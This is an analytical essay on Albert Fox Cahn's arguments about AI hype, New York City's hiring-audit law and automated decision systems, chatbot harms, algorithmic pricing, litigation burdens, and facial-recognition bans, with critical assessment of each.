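# Albert Fox Cahn's views on AI hype, existential risk and AI regulation

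## Cahn's background and New York City's first AI rules, 2018 to 2021

Albert Fox Cahn is a New York civil rights lawyer who writes and campaigns on surveillance and artificial intelligence. He founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a non-profit that litigates and lobbies against state and local surveillance, focusing particularly on its effects on Muslim Americans, immigrants and communities of color. He argues that companies oversell AI, that the harm it already does deserves attention before hypothetical catastrophes, and that governments should ban harmful uses outright. His early arguments on regulation grew out of two New York City measures: a task force on the city's own software, which met in 2018 and 2019, and a 2021 law on the software that employers use in hiring.

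Cahn studied politics and philosophy at Brandeis University and law at Harvard, then advised large companies on technology policy, antitrust and privacy at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. According to his author page at Just Security, he was the first legal director of CAIR-NY, the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, during the first two years of the Trump presidency. He left in January 2019 to found S.T.O.P. and ran it for some years as executive director. S.T.O.P. now lists him as its founder in residence. He is also a visiting scholar at Cambridge University's Pembroke College and Centre of Governance & Human Rights. In 2026 he published the book *Move Slow and Upgrade* with the philosopher Evan Selinger.

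### The Automated Decision Systems Task Force

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or helps officials or firms make them. Governments use such systems to match pupils to schools, look for benefit fraud and direct police patrols. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make New York's agencies publish their systems' source code and let the public test the systems. Officials objected that people would game the systems and that disclosure would weaken the city's security. By December the Council had dropped every disclosure requirement and kept only a task force, which it approved by 47 votes to none. *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" from critics of the process edited by Richardson (2019), gives the fullest history of what followed. Cahn was one of its more than twenty contributors,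 so it is not a neutral source.

Local Law 49 of 2018 gave the task force 18 months to make advisory recommendations on six questions. The first two were which systems should come under new rules and how people affected by a decision could get an explanation of it. The next two were how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected people of one race, sex, religion or other protected group, and what it should do for those harmed. The last two were what agencies should publish about each system and whether they could archive old ones. The law also excused the city from disclosing anything that would interfere with police work or reveal proprietary information, which left the members with little leverage when they asked to see how real systems worked.

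A coalition of advocates recommended Cahn for a seat in January 2018, but Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the head of CAIR-NY instead. Cahn never became a member, but he attended in her place from the first meeting and later called himself "an appointee in all but title". He stopped attending when he left CAIR-NY.

Three months later, on April 4, 2019, Cahn testified about the task force before the Council's technology committee. At the hearing, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, disclosed that the city did not plan to list the systems its agencies used, either for the public or for the task force itself. He and his co-chairs admitted that after almost a year the group had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not examined any of the city's systems. Richardson summarized the outside testimony as a whole, saying that witnesses complained of slow progress and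 little public engagement, and saw no use in convening experts without giving them examples to study. S.T.O.P.'s list of Cahn's testimony also has him speaking directly to the task force on May 30. The list gives the year as 2018, but the forum on that date took place in 2019.

City officials warned that a broad definition of automated decision systems would cover every calculator and spreadsheet, and proposed to cover only algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn considered the warning a straw man. In *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, which Fast Company published in November 2019, he replied that some of the most powerful automation in government still ran on spreadsheets and short scripts, and that officials could build a dangerous system without a "multi-million-dollar natural-language model". On this view, the danger comes from the authority that officials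 give a program, however crude. But the officials had a point. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, an account for S.T.O.P., praised outside advocates for agreeing on a definition within weeks, but their definition covered any "software, system, or process" meant to aid or replace human decisions. That is broader than the statute's wording, which the task force had already found unworkable.

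Cahn's other complaint was that the city withheld data from the task force. He wrote that it already had model cards for dozens of systems and shared none of them. Model cards are documents that set out a model's performance, intended use and training data. He did not name the systems. The chair conceded the larger charge to the Council, that the members never received even a list.

When the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force published its report in November 2019, Cahn compared it to a college paper written the day before the deadline. He counted eight pages of recommendations out of 36, and said that history, biographies and thanks took up more than half. He exaggerated slightly, since going by the table of contents, the recommendations fill nine pages and everything before them sixteen. His criticism of the report's substance was better founded. Four of the law's six questions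 asked for a procedure or process, and the task force largely answered that the city should set up a new office to devise one. The members acknowledged that consensus had sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity".

De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on the day the report came out. His successor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and moved its duties to a new technology office, City & State (2025) reported. The Council eventually passed a law requiring each agency to list its automated decision systems every year, roughly what the task force had requested but never received. But agencies compile the lists themselves, and a state audit in 2026 raised the issue of the city's reliance on self-reporting, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office responded that its latest annual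 report documented a record number of tools.

### How Local Law 144 works

The Council's next attempt dealt with private employers. In November 2021 it voted 38 to 4 to pass Local Law 144, which requires automated hiring tools to undergo bias audits that test whether they select or score groups of people at different rates. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* noted that the bill became law after de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it. It took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

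An employer must first work out whether the law covers its software. The statute applies to tools built on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, read that phrase narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the department's rules, under which a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. A company that ranks applicants purely by a program's score must therefore have the program audited, while a company that uses the same program but weighs its score equally with an interview and a writing test need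 not.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects members of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. American employment lawyers compare such figures with the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that warrants a closer look. In this example, the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8.

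The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to fix a tool that scores poorly, so an employer whose tool scores 0.67 has to publish the number but may keep using the tool. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Cornell University researchers of how employers responded to the law, explains that applicants may ask to be assessed another way, but that the employer has to agree only where another law, such as disability law, requires it. DLA Piper calls this a right to "opt out" in its description of the notice, but it is weaker than that phrase suggests. Fines run from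 $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The department acts on complaints and keeps no central register of audits. It is the only enforcer, since the law gives rejected applicants no right to sue under it. Federal discrimination law still applies, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring a federal case.

### A ban or an audit

Cahn had opposed the bill well before the vote. In April 2021 he and Justin Sherman, S.T.O.P.'s technology adviser, wrote *We don’t need weak laws governing AI in hiring* for Fast Company. The rest of the headline calls for a ban, but in the text they ask only for a moratorium, with employers going back to manual methods "until we have a framework that works".

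Cahn and Sherman argued mainly that a bad rule can be worse than no rule, because it reassures people without protecting them. They wrote that nobody knew whether bias audits worked, and that the bill left software vendors to decide most of what an audit would involve. Even an honest audit of a model would cover only one part of a hiring system. They also feared a feedback loop in which software learns from past hiring decisions, repeats the prejudices in them, and then learns from its own choices. They expected auditing to become useful and welcomed companies that tried it voluntarily, but thought it too immature to write into law.

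The day after the Council voted, S.T.O.P. (2021) urged de Blasio to veto the bill. Cahn predicted in its statement that the measure "will encourage more companies to use biased and invasive AI tools". He developed the point later that month with Evan Enzer, a fellow at S.T.O.P., in Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*. Requiring algorithmic audits in 2021, they argued, was like requiring financial audits before anyone had invented modern accounting rules. A company that failed would face no consequences, vendors would sell their products as city-approved, and the enforcing agency had already told the Council that it lacked the capacity for the work. (They took that agency to be the Commission on Human Rights. The law gave the job to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

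By then, Cahn's proposed remedy had changed from April's moratorium on all hiring tools. He and Enzer wanted a new bill with deep transparency, a right for injured applicants to sue, and "a categorical ban on biased systems". That ban is in tension with the attack on audits, since a city needs some way to find out which systems are biased before it can ban them. The moratorium would avoid this problem by stopping all the tools, but Cahn and Sherman admitted that it would also delay some helpful technology.

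An earlier call for a ban is often attributed to Cahn by mistake. S.T.O.P.'s publication page lists NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, from July 2019, among his op-eds. The piece calls for international laws, strictly enforced by the United Nations, to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, and for American research into countermeasures such as camouflage that confuses machine vision. But the writer describes resigning that January as head of data operations at the AI company Clarifai, a job Cahn never held. The details fit his close colleague Liz O'Sullivan, who left Clarifai in protest over such weapons and who, according to The Markup, was S.T.O.P.'s first technology director.

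Defenders of Local Law 144 compared it to the city's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, which had become a national model. They argued that disclosure would let applicants avoid bad tools and push employers toward better ones. Frida Polli, whose company Pymetrics sold hiring assessments and lobbied for the bill, said in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) that the technology was "incredibly positive" but could do much harm without more transparency. Pymetrics already published fairness audits and stood to gain from a law that required them, as Cahn had pointed out. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who had sat on the task force and had no such stake, valued the disclosure rules because applicants would at least learn that a computer was judging them and on what features. Fortune (2021) reported that she favored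 AI for sifting very large numbers of applications. She was almost as doubtful as Cahn about the audits themselves, calling the requirements "very easy to meet".

The hardest question for Cahn's position is how employers would hire without AI. He and Enzer granted that racism "runs rampant in human hiring" but asserted that AI was worse. Their main evidence was a tool Amazon built in 2014, which marked down graduates of women's colleges. Amazon discovered the fault and abandoned the tool, which can be read equally as a warning about AI or as an example of testing working. A moratorium would have sent applicants back to human recruiters, who have biases of their own, with even less disclosure, because nobody publishes impact ratios for them.

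### What happened after the law took effect

The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, the Cornell researchers had 155 students search the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

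The 95 percent of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. A company may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for that uncertainty. Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans toward firms that recruit Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, they would have missed any notice an employer sent after receiving one.

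Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers could not prove that employers were publishing only favorable results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were, and the law's design gives them a motive to do so.

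Enforcement turned out about as badly as Cahn had said it would. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and, as DLA Piper reports, judged it "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also placed test calls to 311, the city's information line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools under review. The audit was still the New York development that Cunningham and Witt (2026) reported in their August 2026 survey of AI employment rules.

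Cahn was right that the law would be weak and its enforcement weaker. His prediction that it would spread biased tools by giving them the city's approval remains unproven. The Cornell researchers concluded that nobody can know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use the tools. The little evidence available does not support his prediction. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, and a company can hardly defend itself with an audit it has not published.

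The law's failure also does not show that a moratorium would have succeeded. The city would still have needed to define the forbidden tools, and employers would have had the same reasons to decide that theirs fell outside the definition. The department that had found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones would have had to look for software that companies were now hiding. The right to sue, which Cahn and Enzer asked for in November 2021, would have eased that problem by letting applicants enforce the rule themselves, but the city could have added that right to an audit law just as well as to a ban.

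## His view of language models, from GPT-3 to chatbots, 2020 to 2025

Cahn's disputes with City Hall were about software that sorted people, but in September 2020 he turned to GPT-3, a language model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. A language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce more. Cahn thought people were giving GPT-3 too much credit. Some of his reasons were about GPT-3 itself and others were about machines in general, a difference that came to matter as the models improved. By 2024, with chatbots spreading, he was writing less about whether a machine could be an author and more about how talking to chatbots affects people.

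### The Guardian's robot columnist

On September 8, 2020, the Guardian ran an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, had asked GPT-3 for about 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The prompt also included a description of GPT-3 and of what people thought of it. GPT-3 produced eight essays. Porr later told Laura Smith of *California Magazine* that all the content came from them, "but not verbatim", because the Guardian's editors had picked the best of them and spliced them together.

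The Guardian explained some of this in a note beneath the piece. The same day, The Next Web complained in *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) that the small print undercut the headline. Allison Parrish, a programmer and poet, told Smith that crediting AI with the article was like crediting the Pharaoh with the pyramids, which workers built.

The Guardian published Cahn's reply four days later as *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*. It began by discussing jobs. He acknowledged that writers' anxiety was real but called the danger "largely a phantom … at least for now". He wrote that GPT-3 was impressive but was "a sentence generation engine", and that generating paragraphs was "not authorship, not by a long shot".

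Cahn preferred to call writing with GPT-3 computer-assisted authorship, and he traced the practice back to the spellchecker. In 1981, the sellers of a program called WordCheck promised customers that their worries were over. A decade later, the New York Times editorial board wrote that "to work with a computer is never to be alone" and marveled that Spellcheck obeyed when asked. Cahn observed that few people would write so poetically about spellcheck today, implying that GPT-3 would come to seem just as ordinary.

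Cahn also argued that the machine had no volition and did only what people told it to do. People had chosen the essay's "argument, perspective, goal and format", and he thought those choices defined authorship. He compared calling the piece robot-written to calling a car on cruise control self-driving because the driver's foot is off the gas. The editors had also thrown away "nearly 90%" of what GPT-3 produced (he was presumably counting one essay kept out of eight) and edited the rest. Without them, he argued, there would have been no essay, because GPT-3 "has no thoughts of its own".

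Cahn was right about the headline. His comparison with spellcheck is weaker, because a spellchecker corrects sentences that a person wrote, and here the program generated the sentences. His test of authorship would also count some editors as authors. An editor who commissions an op-ed may set its subject, length and point of view, then cut it and move the paragraphs around, but nobody calls the editor its author. By Porr's account, the Guardian's own editors found the process easier than working with a human writer, or at least comparable. On Cahn's argument, GPT-3 can differ from a freelancer only in having no will or thoughts of its own. His argument therefore depends mostly on that claim, which he asserted without arguing for it.

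His reassurance about jobs has a similar gap. A tool that helps writers can still put some of them out of work, since fewer writers can produce the same amount of copy. Porr calculated for Smith that a site with 700 writers could save more than $3 million a year by making half of them 50 percent more efficient. Smith remarked that this probably meant firing people.

Cahn hardly mentioned GPT-3's mistakes, which is surprising because he spent the following year attacking faulty hiring tools. His colleague Liz O'Sullivan wrote TechCrunch's August 2020 article *Here are a few ways GPT-3 can go wrong* with John Dickerson, though S.T.O.P.'s publication page lists it among the op-eds under Cahn's biography.

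Max Woolf, a data scientist who blogs as minimaxir (2020), had estimated in July that 30 to 40 percent of the tweets he generated with GPT-3 were usable as comedy, up from 5 to 10 percent with GPT-2. He considered the resulting failure rate of 60 to 70 percent "patently unsuitable for a production application". His estimate supports Cahn's account of the Guardian essay, since it means somebody in 2020 had to sort the good output from the bad.

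### Chatbots and the people who talk to them

In January 2024 Cahn wrote about language models again, in an Atlantic article with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots*, Cahn and Schneier (2024) admitted that they had both caught themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT. They still called the program an "algebraic assemblage", so Cahn had not changed his mind about what it was. His concern now was that people treat anything that converses as though it had a mind, as they did in the 1960s with Eliza, a very primitive chatbot.

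Cahn and Schneier described two ways this could do harm. Users may come to think of a chatbot as a friend and forget that a company built it and collects what they type. Chatbots could also adjust their conversation to suit their owners' business interests. Cahn and Schneier conceded that the major chatbots did not yet do this, and they included OpenAI's assurance that it did not sell or share personal information for one kind of targeted advertising. They thought market pressure might change this. Their best evidence that software can steer its users came from autocomplete. In one experiment, positive suggestions led people to write more positive restaurant reviews, and negative suggestions led to more negative ones.

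They were more disturbed by the other possibility, that people start to treat one another like software. They wrote that chatbots worked best when users gave precise orders without pleasantries that the model might misread, and that someone who talks that way all day may carry the habit into conversations with people. Companions that are always available may also leave users with unrealistic expectations of human partners. They relied on analogies for this argument, such as the character limits on text messages that made "LOL" an everyday word, and said they did not know whether the effect would harm "one user in a billion or a large portion of them".

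They also allowed that language models might turn out to be "little more than the word processor of tomorrow". Cahn had treated this as the normal course of events in 2020, but by 2024 it was his hopeful scenario. He had once quoted the Times's line about never being alone with a computer as quaint, but now he feared something close to it.

The Atlantic published his *An Autistic Teenager Fell Hard for a Chatbot* that December. The teenager was Cahn's godson. A companion bot told him it loved him, and he struggled to grasp that his girlfriend was not real, a more direct harm than a slow decline in manners. Even a crude chatbot becomes dangerous when a lonely user believes it is real, much as Cahn had argued in 2019 that a spreadsheet becomes dangerous when officials give it authority.

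Others have since reported many more cases. Torney (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that children were using chatbots "at massive scale" and that the harm was no longer theoretical. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026) profiled Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies. Hundreds of people who contacted her blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency. The profile begins with Sewell Setzer, who took his own life at 14 after becoming infatuated with an AI character. It also mentions someone using AI to imitate a dead child. Cahn and Schneier had listed simulated dead relatives among the products companies were developing.

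People who contact a lawyer are not a random sample, and blaming a chatbot does not prove that it caused the harm, so Jain's files cannot show how common such cases are. But one user in a billion would mean at most about eight people worldwide, and if even a tenth of those who contacted her are right, the true number is well above that. These injuries are of the kind Cahn described in December 2024, but they are little evidence of whether chatbots are making people ruder.

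S.T.O.P.'s page lists one more chatbot article, *ChatGPT promised to forget user conversations. A federal court ended that*, published in The Hill in July 2025. Cahn didn't write this one either (its author is Darío Maestro, S.T.O.P.'s senior legal fellow), but it is relevant to the privacy assurances that Cahn and Schneier had quoted from OpenAI.

In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs, including "temporary" and deleted chats. Maestro argued that people confide in a chatbot about their health or money because they expect the record to disappear, but a privacy policy is only a promise that a court, a new owner or a change in the terms of service can override. Once the logs exist, other litigants and the police can ask for them too. He wanted laws to limit how much data companies may collect, and tools that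 never store it.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June because he found it fair to infer that some users would delete chats in which they had infringed copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that October. But the logs it had already saved remained accessible, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted, and the company still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. Maestro's warning therefore stopped applying to new conversations within three months, but it still holds for the old ones.

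### Cahn's 2020 claims and the AI of 2026

Cahn's description of how the Guardian essay was produced was about GPT-3, and later models can't make it false, but it no longer fits the strongest systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of three-part logical conditions. In the new algorithm's running time, the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

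Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal version of its Claude model, and the proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The website hosting the paper labels the paper's text "primarily AI-generated" and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". It's hard to see how people could have made the defining choices in a work they only partly understand.

According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, and produced a partial result, a new lower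 bound. The model then had its copies search for counterexamples, check 54 papers for earlier versions of the result, and prove it again from scratch.

Under Cahn's test of authorship, Sumner chose little beyond the goal. The cruise-control comparison also fails here, because a driver on cruise control still steers, while Sumner left the model to work out how to reach the goal. The model now also did the discarding that Guardian editors had done by hand in 2020.

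The mathematical results do little to address Cahn's worries about the unreliability of chatbots. A model that fails 650 times before it succeeds is not reliable in the ordinary sense, though its task was far harder than writing funny tweets. Its failures were tolerable because mathematics offers ways to catch errors. Even so, Anthropic reports that the model recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and that two of the company's mathematicians examined them. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for an op-ed or a conversation with an infatuated teenager.

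His statement that "these machines" have no originality was general, and in its ordinary sense it has proved false, because language models have since solved problems that had no known answer to repeat. The view was respectable at the time. John DeNero, who taught in Berkeley's AI research lab, told Smith that language systems "just parrot back what they were trained on". But in March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Knuth called it a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Anthropic published *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) that November.

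Cahn could reply that originality requires a will, in which case no discovery could count against him. His claim about volition is also general, and these results do not settle it. Claude began work on the Riemann hypothesis because Sumner told it to, which fits Cahn's view that machines only follow instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude also offered, without being prompted, to write up its findings as a paper, which fits less well. Whether that offer shows volition depends on what the word means, and Cahn never defined it.

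He qualified his claim about jobs with "at least for now", but later in the same essay he wrote, without that qualification, that computers "can't replace us". Because his reasons were that machines lacked originality and depended on human decisions at every stage, the unqualified claim has lost much of its support.

The Riemann project is also relevant to the 2024 essay. Most of Sumner's later messages were encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped the model get past its initial skepticism, but it reports no comparison run without them. If Anthropic is right, the newer models don't need the curt commands that Cahn and Schneier feared people would start using on each other. Sumner's messages are much better evidence for the essay's other concern, that people will talk to a machine as if it were a person even when they know it isn't.

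## Bans, liability and self-regulation, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the broadest federal response to generative AI until then. In a statement that S.T.O.P. (2023) issued the same day, Cahn said that many AI tools on the market were already illegal and that the worst, such as facial recognition, "don't need guidelines, they need a complete ban". He called many of the order's proposals "regulatory theater" that would keep abusive products on sale. He also thought the White House relied too heavily on audits, which companies and agencies could easily game. He had made a similar argument about Local Law 144.

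S.T.O.P. asked instead for an immediate moratorium on the most harmful uses of AI and for changes to civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's records. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* surveyed 75 federal and state bills on AI discrimination and found four main methods: prohibiting a use, regulating the process, regulating a system's inputs and regulating its outputs. Most of the bills fitted AI into existing law. Cahn wanted to prohibit the worst uses and make it easier to sue over much of the rest.

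### Suing over a secret algorithm

In a July 2024 Business Insider essay on pricing, Cahn explained why lawsuits alone were not enough. (prog.world reposted the essay as *How AI is being quietly used to pick your pocket*.) He argued that sellers now know enough about each customer to charge whatever that person will pay, and that the most desperate customers will often pay the most. Coupons also result in different prices for different people, but shoppers can choose whether to look for coupons, while an algorithm sorts shoppers without giving them a choice. American law mostly permits this kind of pricing unless the seller discriminates by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Cahn recalled learning in law school that the Robinson-Patman Act, a Depression-era law against price discrimination, protects shops that buy from wholesalers but not people who buy from shops.

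His evidence was uneven. He repeated an allegation that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low, which Uber denies, and noted that older people are twice as likely as younger ones to carry a phone at least three years old. If the allegation is true, older people may pay more for the same ride. His 2018 figure of 2.5 million price changes a day at Amazon shows that prices change often, but not that two shoppers see different prices at the same moment. Walmart's agreement to buy the television maker Vizio shows that it wanted viewing data, but he could only guess how it would use them. The dating app Tinder was a better example, because Mozilla and Consumers International had found that its prices varied sharply with dozens of variables.

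He also called much AI pricing a regressive tax. Whether it is regressive depends on the seller, since a company that knows what each customer can afford may offer poorer customers a discount to win their business.

The essay expressed hope that shared outrage would move legislators but did not propose a bill. New York acted in 2025 by requiring businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Cahn distrusts this kind of disclosure rule, and the notice does not include what other customers paid.

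Cahn described a legal trap for customers who are shown different prices on their phones. They may need pricing data to sue for discrimination but be able to get it only by suing. If a shop in a Black neighborhood charges more than its sister shop in a white one, testers can visit both, write down the prices and sue. They can't check the prices shown on millions of separate phones.

Judging by its headline, *Shifting AI Litigation Burden Would Help Plaintiffs in Court*, a February 2024 Bloomberg Law op-ed supports shifting the burden of proof in AI lawsuits. S.T.O.P.'s website lists William Owen on its entry for the piece, but he may only have posted it, so the headline is better evidence of the organization's position than of Cahn's own wording.

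American discrimination law already shifts the burden once. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, as The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* explains, a plaintiff need not prove intent to discriminate. A system that looks neutral but harms a protected group in practice is unlawful unless it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design would do so. In an employment case, once the plaintiff shows that a particular practice caused the disparity, the employer must justify it. A secret model makes that first step harder, because the plaintiff may not know what the model measured, how it treated other people or even whether it made the decision.

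Suppose that 400 Black and 400 white people apply for a job, and a program forwards 60 of the Black applicants (15 percent) and 120 of the white applicants (30 percent) to a manager. A rejected Black applicant knows only that she was rejected. Under the ordinary rules, she must find enough facts to make her claim plausible before a court will let her demand the figures. If the law shifted the burden earlier, she would have to show that the employer used the program and that it rejected her. The employer would then have to show that the program did not discriminate unlawfully. It might prove that the job requires a commercial driving license and that the program forwarded every applicant who had one and nobody else. She could still argue that the job can be done without the license. But if the employer could not explain the gap, or refused to open the model, she would win on that point.

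In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell proposed a version of this rule for American courts. Judges would presume that certain opaque systems used in critical areas of life had malfunctioned, and the developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. They argue that whoever is best able to explain a decision should have the duty to explain it.

S.T.O.P. had earlier urged American lawmakers to adopt a modified version of the European Union's proposed liability rules for AI. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have created a presumption, in some cases, that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output, which is milder than a presumption of malfunction. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of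 agreement.

A drawback of burden shifting is that all 340 rejected Black applicants in the example could invoke the presumption, including those without a license, and an employer might settle weak claims to keep its software secret. Cahn's contrast between human and machine discrimination is also open to challenge. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that the causes of human bias are opaque and the data noisy, while an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and anyone running controlled tests can measure its bias. They are right about people who have access to the algorithm, but Cahn was writing about people who do not. If access is the main obstacle, the discovery reform that S.T.O.P. requested in 2023 may be enough, without any presumption of guilt.

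Federal policy has moved the other way. In March 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to cut back its use of disparate impact, the doctrine employment lawyers expected most AI bias claims to fall under. That leaves more enforcement to private plaintiffs. One, Derek Mobley, says AI screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. His suit against the software company Workday became a collective action in May 2025 and was still under way a year later, according to IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026). The trap Cahn described therefore does not catch every applicant, but most have nothing like Mobley's record of rejections to point to.

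### The case for bans

Other people wrote two of the op-eds that S.T.O.P. lists from spring 2024, but they share Cahn's preference for asking whether a system should exist before asking how to audit it. *New York’s AI Policy Falls Short On Surveillance* (Lin, 2024) examined the policy that Governor Kathy Hochul's administration issued for state agencies that January. The policy required risk assessments, human approval of decisions that affect the public and an inventory of AI systems. Lin considered it a step in the right direction but objected that it never defined an unacceptable risk or specified when an agency should abandon a system. It also did not bind the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which was using AI to track fare evasion and planned to put cameras in all 6,455 subway cars.

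The inventory also had gaps. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, and several high-profile programs were missing, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). A state law enacted in 2024 partly addressed Lin's question about whether to use a system at all. MultiState's *New York AI Policy Overview* describes the law as prohibiting agencies from using automated decision systems in public assistance and in matters that affect civil liberties, safety or welfare. However, the law as passed allowed systems under meaningful human review, so it is less of a ban than that summary suggests.

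In *AI is causing massive hiring discrimination based on disability* (The Hill, April 2024), Sarah Roth and Becca Delbos of S.T.O.P. argued that adding disability to New York City's bias audits would not help. They wrote that disabilities are so varied that including more disabled people in the training data would not make a program judge them fairly. Hiring software may mark down an applicant for a six-month gap caused by illness, score a stammer as poor speech or treat a blind applicant's lack of eye contact as inattention. They wanted companies to stop using AI in personnel decisions altogether.

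These examples are plausible, but Roth and Delbos said only that software may do these things and did not measure how often it does. They also acknowledged that human recruiters devalue disabled applicants. They said that a recruiter *can* make allowances for an illness, but that does not show that recruiters usually do.

A ban would also remove tools that are better than the people they replace. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition with no interest in selling software, argues in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* that a program that accurately measures skill might be preferable to a manager who favors people in his own social network. It adds that data such as cash flow could help lenders extend credit to more people. Roth and Delbos would reply that the bias in hiring tools cannot be removed, but that is a claim about all future software, and their article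 does not establish it. Cahn and his co-author were more careful in 2021, when they conceded that a moratorium would delay some helpful technology.

Facial recognition is a better candidate for a ban, although one popular argument for banning it is getting weaker. A 2021 headline on S.T.O.P.'s list of op-eds called the technology "too prone to errors", an objection vendors can answer by reducing the errors. Those errors have done harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a false match. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not. Better software might have prevented the false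 match, but the police could have avoided arresting her anyway by watching the footage.

The Atlantic's *The Facial-Recognition Sham* (August 2025), which S.T.O.P. lists without a byline, warns that losing anonymous access to the internet would give companies and government agencies more power than ever to track people, and compares the result to China's centralized systems. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because a face scan that never made a mistake would make tracking easier. For the same reason, Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* for banning even uses that look benign, since they accustom people to the technology. Hartzog thus accepts the loss of useful applications. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely one thinks it is that unlocking a phone with a face scan leads to mass surveillance, which is hard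 to test before it happens.

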